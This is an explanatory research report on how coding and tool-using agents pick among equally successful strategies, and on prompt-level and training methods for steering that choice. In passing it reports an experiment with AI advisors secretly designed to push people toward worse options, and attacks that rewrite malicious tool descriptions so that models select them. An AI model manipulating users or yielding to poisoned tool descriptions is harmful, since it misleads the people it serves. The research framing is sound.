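When users of a reflection chatbot could not see its default topic, they chose that topic less than half the time. *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026) studied 62 people using the chatbot to think through a major decision in their own lives. The chatbot sorts a user's thoughts into three topics: feelings and values, practical circumstances, and past experience. It scores each topic by adding the number of distinct thoughts to the number of follow-ups. By default, it steers the conversation to the topic with the lowest score.

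For the study, the chatbot paused before changing topic. It described the imbalance, asked the user to explain it, and listed the possible next topics in random order, followed by the option to end the conversation. It recorded its own default choice but never showed it to the user. Users chose that default 105 out of 232 times (45%). In the other 127 cases, they moved to a different neglected topic 46% of the time, stayed with the topic they had covered most 42% of the time, and otherwise ended the conversation.

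The 45% is not directly comparable with the analysts' 86%. The analysts chose between two options, while chatbot users could have up to four, so chance agreement would be about 25% instead of 50%. One way to correct for this is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which gives 0.72 for the analysts and 0.27 for the chatbot users.

The 45% shows how often the chatbot's rule matched what the user wanted to do next, since a hidden default can't persuade anyone. The analysts' result, by contrast, mainly shows influence, because a randomly chosen side would match their own preferences only half the time on average.

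Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The chatbot showed every option and argued for none, whereas the coding agent argued for one option and seldom presented the other. Chatbot users were also deciding about their own lives and knew their situation better than the chatbot did, while the analysts were advising a fictional cooperative in an unfamiliar field. Because the studies differed in all these ways at once, we can't tell which difference matters most. Repeating the farming task with some agents arguing for both options would isolate the effect of arguing for only one.

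### Why approval afterwards says little about expectations

Coin flips set the agent's side regardless of what the analysts wanted, so when an analyst already had a preference, the agent matched it only half the time on average. A survey at the end would still have found analysts agreeing with the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions. Approval is the only one of the three meanings of "expected" that can be measured after the run, and by then the agent may have changed what the analysts approve of.

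The participants who had already taken a side show how little their final choices reveal. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, and the 53-point effect implies that they switched in about 7% when it agreed. They therefore ended on the agent's side about 93% of the time if they had started there and 60% if they had not. The coin made the two cases equally likely, so the probability that someone who ended on the agent's side had started there is

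0.93 / (0.93 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61.

Without knowing the final choice, the best estimate would be 0.50. The agent usually spoke first, so these numbers come from a minority of the decisions, but they suggest that agreement afterwards is only slightly informative.

People can also approve of advice that moves them towards a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options before and after consulting an AI advisor. Two of the three advisors were secretly meant to promote an inferior option. In financial scenarios, they shifted preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points, yet 87% and 79% of participants called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral advisor. Unlike the equally successful strategies this report covers,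 these options differed in quality.

### Recording the expectation first

A study could avoid the problem by asking users what they expect before the agent starts:

1. The researchers choose a task and run at least two strategies to confirm that both pass the task check.
2. The user writes down their expectation in all three senses, or that they have no preference.
3. A coin flip determines which strategy the agent uses. A second random draw determines whether the agent argues for it, presents the case for each strategy or gives no explanation.
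4. The user sees the result and accepts or rejects it.

Users' approval is good evidence of what they expected only if they accept expected strategies much more often than unexpected ones. Comparing approval rates between the agents that argue for their choice and those that stay silent would show how much approval comes from persuasion.

The second step could itself change the outcome, because people who have written down an answer may defend it or start thinking about alternatives. Another group should therefore skip that step. If this group accepts the agent's choices more often, asking first has made users less deferential, and the other groups' acceptance rates will understate how much people defer in ordinary use.

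Existing studies already use parts of this design. Sabour and colleagues recorded participants' preferences before they received advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) built three AI advisors from each participant's own values. One matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, another matched only the decision, and the third matched only the reasons. This sets a personal standard before the participant judges the advisors, but a person's values don't show how they expect an agent to carry out a task.

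### When deferring costs nothing

None of this shows that deferring harmed the analysts. If two strategies are equally good for the user, accepting the agent's choice saves the effort of choosing.

An agent's help can also be more valuable than choosing independently between defensible options. IT之家 reports that 6% of analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, and that the median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. But the comparison group was only 11 people who had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or working habits.

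Deferring has no downside only if the strategies are equally good on everything the user cares about, including things the check leaves out. The two measures of productivity were equally defensible because the board had not said what it meant by productivity. If the board was worried about costs, it had a reason to prefer yield relative to operating costs, and the analyst could have learned this by asking.

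The user must also be able to recognise a tie. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports on 20 professionals who did the same data-science hiring assessment with the same AI agent. Participants who delegated more work finished more of the assessment, but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. They chose how much to delegate, so weaker skills could explain both the delegation and the errors. Still, users can't limit their deference to harmless choices if they can't judge the agent's work.

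Even when the options are truly tied, deferring to the agent can mislead people who treat the user's choice as an independent judgement. Two analysts who chose at random in all four decisions would make identical choices about 6% of the time. If each independently followed the same agent default 86% of the time, their choices would be identical about 33% of the time. A reader could mistake their agreement for confirmation. According to IT之家, the researchers call this false consensus.

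Coding agents were fairly common in some research fields by early 2026. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists and found that 20% of all respondents and 39% of economists used one regularly. These shares may be too high for the fields as a whole, because the survey recruited people for a study that offered access to Claude.

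## How can the choice be steered without retraining the model?

Developers and users who can't retrain a model can still change its prompt or the software around it. Some methods only stop an arbitrary feature, such as list order, from determining which of several equally successful strategies the agent picks. Steering the agent towards the strategy a user expects is harder, because someone first has to find out what that strategy is.

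### Shuffling the list

The easiest method is to shuffle the list of tools before each request. Over many requests, no tool gains an advantage from its position, but the model can still pick one tool more often because of its name or description.

Shuffling the tool list counters position bias but not a preference for a particular tool. GPT-4.1 mini's scores in *BiasBusters* match those of a model that calls its favourite of five tools in 41% of runs, whichever tool is listed first in 53%, and a random tool in the other 6%. If the list always starts with some other tool, that tool gets 54% of the calls, the favourite 42% and the remaining three about 1% each. If the list is shuffled, the favourite gets 53% and the other four get 12% each, so the shares are closer to even but the favourite gets more calls than before. Blankenstein and colleagues therefore recommend shuffling only against position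 bias and write that a preference for a particular tool needs "deeper intervention".

Shuffling also makes the choice of tool less predictable for the individual user. A model that chooses by list order is consistent while the order stays the same, but if the list is shuffled for every request, repeating a request can lead to a different tool.

### Filtering, then picking at random

To deal with both biases, Blankenstein and colleagues stopped using the main model to choose the tool. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and returns only the tools that can handle it. Ordinary code then picks one of these at random, with equal probability. This adds one call to a small model per request.

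They tested the filter on 1,000 requests for which two to five tools would work. Of the tools it returned, 99.6% could do the job (its *precision*), so it almost never let in a useless tool. It returned 88.6% of the tools that could do the job (its *recall*) and found exactly the right set for 69% of requests. The results depended on how many tools were usable:

| Usable tools | Share of them returned | Exact set returned |
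|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.2% | 54.3% |
| 3 | 88.5% | 73.5% |
| 4 | 96.3% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 53.5% |

The figures for two tools imply that the filter returned only one of them for the other 45.7% of requests, so the filter alone determined which tool was called in those cases. If the filter always dropped the same tool, the other would get 73% of all calls. Blankenstein and colleagues infer from the high recall that the filter is unbiased on average, but recall doesn't show whether it drops every tool equally often.

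In the three groups of tools for which GPT-4.1 mini's choices are plotted, the method spread those choices much more evenly. One weather service still got fewer calls than the rest, perhaps because the model had trouble calling it correctly even when it was the only tool available.

Picking at random among five equivalent services is fair to providers, because each can expect a fifth of the calls, but it makes the agent harder for its user to predict. If an agent uses one tool 60% of the time and four others 10% each, a user who always predicts the favourite is right 60% of the time. If the agent picks at random, any prediction is right only 20% of the time. The entropy of the agent's choices rises from 1.23 to 1.61 nats, the maximum for five options. Entropy is the lowest average surprise a user can reach, however well they know the agent.

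A developer could avoid much of this by picking a tool at random once per user and keeping that choice. Each provider would still get about a fifth of the users, and each user would see the same tool every time. But the random pick would still ignore what the user wants, as well as any differences in speed or reliability that the filter doesn't check.

### Choosing the plan a person expects

*Explicable planning*, a method from robotics, directly favors the strategy people would expect. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It can close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may be its easiest plan, but nobody would expect it.

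The method works as follows:

1. A designer lists the agent's possible actions, with their effects and costs.
2. The designer builds another model, of what the person believes the agent can do and what each action costs.
3. A planning program computes the cheapest plans under the person's beliefs. These are the *expected plans*.
4. The program measures how far each plan the agent could really carry out is from the nearest expected plan.
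5. The agent takes the plan with the lowest value of

cost of the plan + α × distance from the expected plan,

where α sets how much the distance counts.

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, use three distances. The simplest compares the sets of actions:

action distance = 1 − (number of actions in both plans) / (number of actions in either plan).

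In the photo task, suppose the user expects the agent to read the dates, save a list of the old names, rename the files and open the folder to show the result. The agent works through a command line and can't open a folder window, so it can't carry out this plan in full. It has two plans that pass the task check, and each of their steps costs 1:

| Plan | Cost | Actions shared with the expected plan | Distance | Total with α = 1 |
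|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the dates, save the old names, rename the files | 3 | 3 of 4 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| Read the dates, copy each photo under its new name, delete the originals | 3 | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 3.83 |

Because the costs tie exactly, any positive α leads the agent to rename the files. In a near-tie, the value of α matters. If copying and deleting brought the second plan's cost down to 2.5, the agent would rename the files only if α were above about 0.86. Choosing α therefore means deciding how much extra cost to accept for a more familiar plan.

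The action distance ignores the order of actions, so it is zero between a plan in which a car signals before changing lanes and one in which it signals afterwards, even though a passenger would notice the difference. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore add a distance based on which steps make later steps possible and another based on the state of the world after each step. A statistical model trained on people's ratings combines the three distances into a predicted score.

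### Do people find these plans more understandable?

In both studies, people gave better scores to the plans the method chose. Kulkarni and colleagues simulated a self-driving car and asked ten people to mark each of its actions as explicable or not. On all 13 test problems, the method's plan scored higher on average than the most efficient plan. The two plans were equally efficient in six of the problems, and the more explicable plan was less efficient in the other seven.

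Another test involved a delivery robot and nine people. The robot's most efficient plan could put a drink and an electronic device on the same tray. The method chose separate trips, which were less efficient but scored higher.

Zhang and colleagues showed 13 people videos of a robot building towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but they looked just like the light ones, so the plan that took the least effort could look needlessly long. On average, viewers could connect 98% of the actions in the method's plans to the task, compared with 78% for the least-effort plans. They rated the method's plans 9.65 out of 10 and the least-effort plans 6.92. The researchers had picked problems on which the least-effort plan was likely to look odd, so the difference would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks. In a separate simulation, plans that took the viewer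 into account were about 7% longer on average, though the paper rounds this to about 10%.

### The difficulty of modelling expectations

The model of the person's beliefs is hard to build, and Zhang and colleagues call it "inherently hidden". They avoided building it by training a program on plans in which someone had labelled the apparent purpose of each action. For the block towers, this meant labelling plans for 23 problems by hand.

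Kulkarni and colleagues built the model for the car from 20 licensed drivers' answers to a questionnaire. They followed the majority on six of the eight questions and left out the other two, on which the drivers split 11 to 9. One of these was whether a car should signal when it drifts from the centre of its lane. A single model can't represent both groups of drivers, so an agent that serves many people may need a model of each group. The questions were about what a car should do, so the answers show what people would approve of, which may differ from what they would predict.

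None of these tests involved a language model. A coding agent has no short list of actions with known costs, so a developer would need another way to generate and compare its plans. Records of users' predictions would help, but few studies of language-model agents collect them.

An agent can also change the user's expectation instead of its own plan. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) treats conforming to a person's expectations and changing them through explanation as two uses of the same model of that person. If the photo agent announces that it will write a script, the user will expect one before the agent starts. This doesn't help a user who would disapprove of the script, unless the agent also waits for an answer. Explanations also take up the user's attention, and the book warns that the same models can be used to deceive people.

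### Putting the preference in writing

Often, the user or developer can more simply write the preference down. They can put it in the tool's description, but the description swaps in *BiasBusters* showed that the effect of an edit is hard to predict. Sellers can also edit descriptions to influence the choice. Blankenstein and colleagues cite attacks in which someone rewrites a malicious tool's entry so that models select it.

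Developers can steer coding agents more directly through an *instruction file*, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which describes the project and its rules and which agents read at the start of a session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found such a file in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active projects. Naming a tool in the file influences the choice. In an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, summarised in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026), agents used tools named in the file far more often than other tools.

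Voria and colleagues measured how often agents follow such instructions in real projects. They collected instruction files from 268 projects, along with the code changes that agents made while each file was in force. A language model extracted the instructions and wrote small programs to check whether the changes followed them. This method could test 2,053 instructions. Agents followed the average instruction in 59.8% of the changes to which it applied, but they followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and never followed 37.3%.

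Part of the split may come from the measurement. Only 71% of the 94 checking programs the researchers inspected tested the instruction correctly. A common error was to treat an example in the file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement, which makes an agent look disobedient when it isn't. Half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, and with a single change the rate can only be 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five relevant changes, 86% were still at one extreme or the other.

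The study also can't show how much the files changed the agents' behavior, because it has no comparison with agents that lacked the instruction. An agent may follow a rule because it would have worked that way anyway.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) solved this problem by testing a rule that no agent would follow by chance. The rule, written in a configuration file, required Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with a particular comment. Without the file, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 60–68% of functions in the main comparisons. Opus 4.7 added it to about 82%, but ran in a newer version of Claude Code, which may account for some of the difference.

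The rule's position in the file, the file's length and a contradictory rule in a second file had no detectable effect on compliance. A tool's position in a list, by contrast, does affect which tool an agent picks. But compliance with the rule fell during some sessions. Across sessions in which Sonnet built a dashboard, it followed the rule in 98% of the first three component functions it wrote and in 14% of those from the sixteenth onwards. McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, and it did not appear in every task. Still, a user with a long task may need to repeat a preference or have a program check that the agent follows it.

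### Choosing between two conventions

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested instructions that settle which of two workable options an agent uses, rather than ones that add a task, such as requiring a comment. They built 40 small Python projects in which the code followed one convention and the instruction file prescribed another, such as printing messages instead of logging them. Each convention appeared in the code in some projects and in the instruction file in others, so a model's own preference couldn't explain the overall result.

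The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Their rate is well above those in the other two studies:

| Study | What the agent had to do | How often it complied |
|---|---|---|
| Voria and colleagues | Follow varied instructions in real projects | 59.8% on average |
| McMillan | Add a comment to every function | 60–68% with Sonnet 4.6 |
| Xu and Wu | Use the file's convention over the code's | 86.4% with Sonnet 5.5, 93.9% with GPT-6 Sol |

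Xu and Wu used newer models and short tasks, which may explain some of the gap. It may also be easier for an agent to follow an instruction about how to do a required step than to remember an extra step. If so, written preferences should work particularly well when several strategies are equally successful.

Every Claude Code run passed the tests whichever convention it used, so the choices were equally successful by that measure. Codex usually passed too, but in 20 of its 80 runs it changed old code to fit the file, which broke the project's own tests in 17 of those runs.

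The high compliance is also a risk when files are out of date, as Xu and Wu designed theirs to be. An old line in the file leads the agent to use print even after the team has moved to logging. Claude Code noticed the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and still mostly followed the file. Outdated files are probably common. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company projects that found developers had never modified 73.8% of such files after adding them.

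One added sentence reversed the result by telling the agents to follow the existing code wherever the documentation disagreed with it, and to report the disagreement. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting old code. Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to the model receiving the documentation file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority. The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a direct order to follow the code might work whatever caused the original behaviour.

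The sentence could also harm a project that is changing its conventions. If the team has just updated the file and most of the code still follows the old style, the sentence would lead the agent to keep using the old style. Xu and Wu tested only projects where the file was out of date.

Xu and Wu put the sentence in the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project that person opens. This is a simple form of remembered preference, and the agents followed it in about nine choices out of ten. They didn't test preferences that an agent records by itself, because they switched off Claude Code's automatic memory. They also suggest that companies put the same rule in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before the user's request, but they didn't test this.

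A written preference seems to work better when it names the option to use than when it names an influence to ignore. In the mock shop, the instruction to ignore position was largely ineffective.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files raised the cost of a task by about 20%. Success rates rose slightly when developers had written the file and fell slightly when a model had. Voria and colleagues cite a study by Lulla and colleagues in which agents with a file finished in 28.6% less time, so the effect on cost probably depends on the file and the task.

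### What the companies' published rules cover

When nobody has stated a preference, the agent relies on behaviour that its developer trained into it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of the behaviour they intend.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that an agent should fill in missing details itself while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". When instructions conflict, a ranking called the chain of command determines whether to follow OpenAI's, the developer's or the user's. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) also lists ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes, including controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and "staying within bounds".

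These rules exclude some strategies but don't determine which of the others an agent should use. A photo agent that follows them should leave the videos in the next folder alone, but it can either click or write a script if both affect only the photos. Models can also fall short of the behavior the rules describe, as GPT-5.5 did when it followed most of the distractors in the TAB benchmark.

Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a statement of the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude, with a crucial role in training. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic) says it covers how Claude should balance helpfulness to Anthropic, to businesses that build on the model and to end users. Anthropic can add more specific guidelines, including on connections to outside tools, to give Claude context it lacks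 by default. Such a guideline could determine which of several equally suitable tools Claude uses, but Anthropic would be making that choice, so it could still differ from what a particular user expects.

### Asking the fewest questions

An agent that doesn't know what the user expects can ask. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) study how to do this with as few questions as possible. They focus on requirements that users leave out because they think the agent can't avoid meeting them. For example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum and expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre. The tourist doesn't know about the metro, so they don't think to ask for a route above ground.

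Tulli and colleagues call a situation that every route to the goal passes through a *bottleneck*. Crossing the river is a bottleneck in the tourist's picture of the city but not in the agent's. Their method finds the bottlenecks in each of a set of possible user beliefs and treats them as candidates for unstated goals. It then works out which candidates the agent can achieve together, and queries the user about one candidate at a time.

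To choose the next question, the method calculates the expected cost of asking about each candidate s:

cost of the question + P(user wants s) × V(yes) + P(user does not want s) × V(no),

where V is the expected cost of the questions still needed after that answer. V is zero once the agent has a plan that covers every goal the user might still have, or once it knows that no plan can cover the goals the user has confirmed. The agent therefore doesn't need to learn exactly what the user wants. It can stop asking as soon as one plan would satisfy all the remaining possibilities.

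Suppose the photo agent has only a command line and identifies three things the user may want but didn't mention: a way to recover the old names, unchanged file dates, and the chance to watch each name change. It can save the old names and preserve the dates in the same run, so it does both without asking. It can't show the changes in a file manager, so it asks only about that. If the user doesn't need to watch, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, it reports that it can't do the job as the user wants.

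In simulated grid worlds, the method usually needed fewer questions than asking about every candidate. On 4×4 grids, it asked an average of 2.0 to 3.3 questions, depending on the type of world, while asking about every candidate took 3.7 to 4.8. On 8×8 grids, it asked 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the four types. In the fourth, both approaches took 3.2. Each set-up had only three runs, and a program answered the questions. On the larger grids, the method needed more than five minutes of computation to rule out options, and a real computer task has far more possible situations than a grid of 64 squares.

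### When a question costs more than a wrong guess

The method by Tulli and colleagues never guesses. It keeps asking until it has a plan that is certain to meet the unstated goals or knows that none exists. In practice, a wrong guess is sometimes cheaper than a question. If the user's answer settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when

cost of the question < chance that the guess is wrong × cost of a wrong guess.

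Suppose answering a question takes the user 30 seconds, and the photo agent's best guess has a 20% chance of being wrong. If undoing the wrong strategy takes ten minutes, guessing wastes two minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If the agent has saved the old names and can undo its work in one minute, guessing wastes only 12 seconds on average, so it should go ahead. An agent can therefore avoid some questions by making its actions reversible. When the user doesn't care which strategy the agent uses, nothing will need undoing, so the agent can skip the question.

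A question from the agent is a much bigger problem when nobody is there to answer it. In McMillan's unattended tests, Opus 4.7 replied with a question and wrote no code in 38 of 150 runs. Almost all of those runs were on two of the five tasks, adding a login system and reorganising a sidebar. The model stopped to ask in 40% of runs without an instruction file and 18% of runs with one, which suggests that a file can remove the need for some questions.

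The wording of the question also affects the answer. The analysts in the farming trial mostly adopted whichever option the agent argued for, so if an agent recommends one strategy while asking, the user's answer may only repeat the agent's preference. The answer would better indicate what the user expected if the agent described the options evenly.

A user who faces the same choice repeatedly can also save the answer in an instruction file. In the example with the one-minute undo, a 30-second question isn't worth asking for a single task. If the answer applies to three or more tasks, it saves at least 36 seconds of expected correction time, which is more than the 30 seconds the question takes.

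## How can training make the expected strategy win?

Retraining can change a model's habits, which prompts and shuffled lists leave in place. The most direct method is to give a slightly higher reward when the model succeeds in the expected way. Developers can also keep several strategies in use during training so that a prompt can select one later, or teach the expected strategy from examples. In every case, they must first decide which strategy users expect and how to recognise it in a run.

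### A small bonus breaks an exact tie

Xu calls this the tie-breaker effect and states it in Proposition 3.2 of *The Policy Cliff*. Suppose actions a₁ and a₂ are both optimal in situation s under a reward R. For any positive ε, however small, there is another reward that never differs from R by more than ε and under which

Q*(s, a₂) > Q*(s, a₁).

The proof works backwards from values to rewards. Xu raises the value of a₂ by ε/(1 + γ), where γ is the discount factor, and leaves the values of the other optimal actions in s unchanged. Xu then uses the Bellman equation, which links an action's value to its immediate reward and the value of what follows, to find the reward that would produce these values. This reward differs from the original by at most ε.

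A simple bonus is enough for the photo task. Scripts and clicking both earn 1 when they pass. If the developer adds a bonus b to passing runs that clicked, clicking earns 1 + b. Any positive b makes clicking the only optimal strategy, because the bonus only has to exceed the gap between the two scores, which is zero here.

The optimal policy therefore switches from always scripting to always clicking when a bonus of 0.001 moves from scripts to clicking. Xu writes that a model's behaviour can "snap" to the preferred style in the same way. But the proposition only compares the best policies for two different rewards. It doesn't describe how behaviour changes during training, which can be slow to reach the new optimum.

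Plain softmax ascent is an example. If only scripts and clicking remain and both always pass, clicking's share p changes according to

d/dt ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2b × p × (1 − p).

Halving the bonus doubles the training time needed. Training also takes longer when the expected strategy starts with a smaller share. Raising clicking's share to 50% takes about 16 times as long from 3.5% as from 37.5%, so a developer should add the bonus before training has almost eliminated the expected strategy.

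GRPO can produce a much more sudden switch between strategies, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose all eight attempts in a group pass, two by clicking and six by using a script. Without a bonus for clicking, the group produces no update. With a bonus, each clicking run gets an advantage of 1.73 and each script run gets −0.58, whether the bonus is 0.5 or 0.001. If the group also contains failures, a bonus of 0.001 makes almost no difference. An agent trained with such a small bonus would first learn to pass and then switch quickly to clicking.

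By the same arithmetic, training would amplify a tiny reward difference that nobody intended. Xu reports an experiment in which a slight change to one of three reward models led to widespread changes in a large model's safety scores. The experiment compares single training runs, so ordinary variation between runs could explain part of the changes.

### What the bonus costs in a near-tie

Suppose the expected strategy passes 98% of the time and its rival always passes. If the developer pays the bonus only on success, the expected strategy earns more on average when

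0.98 × (1 + b) > 1, which means b > 0.0204.

An agent that then always uses the expected strategy succeeds two percentage points less often. In general, the bonus must exceed the difference between the two strategies' success rates divided by the expected strategy's success rate. If the expected strategy succeeds 60% of the time and the other 90%, the bonus must exceed 0.5, and an agent that switches to the expected strategy succeeds 30 percentage points less often.

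The bonus should therefore reflect how much users care about the agent using the expected strategy. With a bonus of exactly 0.0204, the developer treats one extra failure as no worse than 49 successes achieved the unexpected way. This trade-off may be reasonable for the photo agent if the user can run it again, but not for an agent that sends payments.

Paying the bonus on every run, including failures, would lower the threshold only from 0.0204 to 0.02. It would also reward the agent for failing in the expected style, which is a problem on hard tasks where style is much easier to learn than success. A reward that Xu discusses as a tie-breaker has this weakness. Aggarwal and Welleck trained models to reason at a requested length with

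reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.0003 × |requested tokens − actual tokens|.

A penalty of 0.3 per thousand tokens can trade accuracy for length as well as break ties. Missing the requested length by 3,333 tokens cancels the whole reward for a correct answer, so a wrong answer of exactly the right length scores higher than a correct one that misses by 4,000 tokens. The models still followed the requested lengths and were more accurate than a baseline with a hard token limit.

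### How large a bonus must be under a KL penalty

A KL penalty protects the model's old habits, so the bonus has to overcome them. Suppose two strategies tie exactly and the starting model prefers the unexpected one by 9 to 1. By the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, a bonus b multiplies the odds of the expected strategy by exp(b/β). It becomes the likelier of the two when

exp(b/β) / 9 > 1, which means b > β × ln 9.

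At β = 0.01 the threshold is about 0.022. The penalty also smooths the jump, as these shares for the expected strategy show:

| Bonus | Share at β = 0.01 | Share at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.002 | 12% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 23% | 99.96% |
| 0.022 | 50% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.05 | 94% | Over 99.99% |

With β = 0.01, reaching 99% requires a bonus of about 0.068, three times the threshold. If a small bonus has no visible effect, the reason may be a strong penalty.

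If the expected strategy also fails 2% of the time by chance, the bonus has to make up for both the lower success rate and the model's old habit. The threshold at β = 0.01 is then about 0.043. These figures assume that the training code uses the rewards without rescaling them. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which can make a much smaller bonus sufficient.

Xu also analyses a bonus for randomness, which adds α times the entropy of the agent's choices to the reward. Under this bonus, changing the reward by Δ can shift the optimal policy by a total variation distance of at most Δ/(2α(1 − γ)). For a single choice (γ = 0) with α = 0.1, adding 0.02 to one strategy's reward can move at most 10% of the probability. The randomness bonus prevents sudden changes in the policy, but it also pulls tied strategies towards equal probability, regardless of which one the user expects.

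### Inverse probability scaling

One bonus favours the same strategy for everyone. Where users differ, a developer may want a model that retains several strategies and switches on request. Ordinary training works against this because a more common strategy contributes to more of the updates. Sinha and colleagues counter this with *inverse probability scaling*, which divides each reward by how often its outcome occurs. Their version for GRPO has four steps:

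1. Sample a group of attempts at the task.
2. Calculate what share of the group ended in each outcome.
3. Divide each attempt's reward by the share of its outcome. If the share is below a set minimum, use the minimum, so that a rare outcome can't get an enormous reward.
4. Run the usual GRPO update with the new rewards.

In a group with four passing scripts, two passing clicking runs and two failures, counting each strategy as an outcome makes each passing script's reward 1/0.5 = 2 and each passing clicking run's 1/0.25 = 4. The group average is 2, so after normalisation each script has an advantage of 0, each clicking run 1.41 and each failure −1.41. Ordinary GRPO would have pushed harder towards scripts.

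Under idealised training, the balance point gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward:

p(i) = r(i) / sum over k of r(k).

Tied outcomes get equal shares, regardless of the model's prior. Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers, and measured what fraction of those answers each trained model produced:

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
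|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The result for causal graphs is the best from 15 combinations of group size and minimum share, whose results ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%. The method therefore needs tuning, although even the worst combination beat GRPO. In a drug-discovery test with a fixed budget, the method found 7,371 distinct high-scoring molecules, compared with 5,695 for an established method.

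But these experiments balance only the final outcomes. A run that uses a script and a run that clicks produce the same file names, so the published method would count them as one outcome and would not adjust how often the agent uses each. Sinha and colleagues found that their trained policy still collapsed onto a few paths within each outcome. A developer who wants to keep both strategies would have to label each run by strategy, as in the example above.

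### Mesh Learning

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* introduces Mesh Learning, which acts on the strategies a model uses to solve problems. Before training, another language model writes short descriptions of four different methods for each problem, leaving out calculations and answers. The model in training attempts the problem under each description, so it practises all four methods. A penalty then holds back any strategy that grows faster than the others.

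To define the penalty, let zᵢ be the average log-probability of the correct solutions that use strategy i, and let zᵢ(start) be the same average under the starting model. The penalty is

μ × KL(uniform ‖ softmax(z − z(start))),

where μ sets its strength and the uniform distribution gives each strategy an equal share. If every strategy has grown by the same amount, the penalty is zero, so it doesn't discourage general improvement. Suppose there are two strategies and the score for scripts has grown by 2 more than the score for clicking. The softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12, so the penalty pushes scripts down and clicking up, each with a strength of 0.38μ.

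Comparing strategies by growth instead of current share should roughly preserve their starting proportions. A 9-to-1 preference for scripts can persist if both strategies improve equally, while inverse probability scaling would move them towards an even split.

On the 2026 AIME problems, Mesh Learning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for the best ordinary training method, a difference of about four of the competition's 30 problems. Across two Qwen models and four benchmarks, Mesh Learning beat the strongest ordinary method by between 1.6 and 13.4 points. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Qwen3-4B solved 56.4% of tasks with Mesh Learning, compared with 52.2% with DAPO. With 128 attempts at each AIME problem, Mesh Learning's advantage grew to as much as 32.6 points, which suggests that the model had kept more usable ways to solve the problems.

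### Keeping a strategy is not choosing it

A model that uses two strategies equally often gives users the one they expect only half the time. Under inverse probability scaling, a small bonus for the expected strategy barely helps. If scripts earn 1 and clicking earns 1.022, clicking's share at the balance point is 50.5%, and a 90% share would require nine times the reward for scripts. A model trained with Mesh Learning also doesn't consult the user. It proposes a method itself and then checks whether the method suits the problem.

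The alternative strategies are useful to a user only if the agent can still switch to them when instructed. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) measures this by comparing the strategies a model uses with and without an instruction. The two distributions can become alike for opposite reasons. If the photo agent now clicks in 95% of runs whether or not the user asks it to, clicking has become its default. If it clicks in 3% of runs even when asked, it has lost the ability to switch. Developers should therefore measure both conditions throughout training.

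Training can also reward switching directly. The developer states the expected strategy in the prompt, varies it between tasks and gives a bonus only when the run uses that strategy. The length-control experiment did this with target lengths, and a single model learned to meet different targets. That work includes no similar test with tools or ways of operating a computer, but the reward would be easy to write, since a program can read which tools an agent called. The user's expectation could then come from an instruction file.

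### Examples can introduce a strategy that a bonus cannot

Bonuses strengthen only what the model already does. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general rule for this from an equation in evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if a run uses the expected strategy and 0 otherwise, and let ω be the factor by which a training update multiplies that run's probability. Then

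change in the strategy's share = covariance of ω and s.

If no run uses the strategy, a bonus for it has no effect, no matter how large. If the model uses the strategy once in 1,000 runs, it appears in only 1.6% of groups of 16 runs, so the bonus rarely has an effect.

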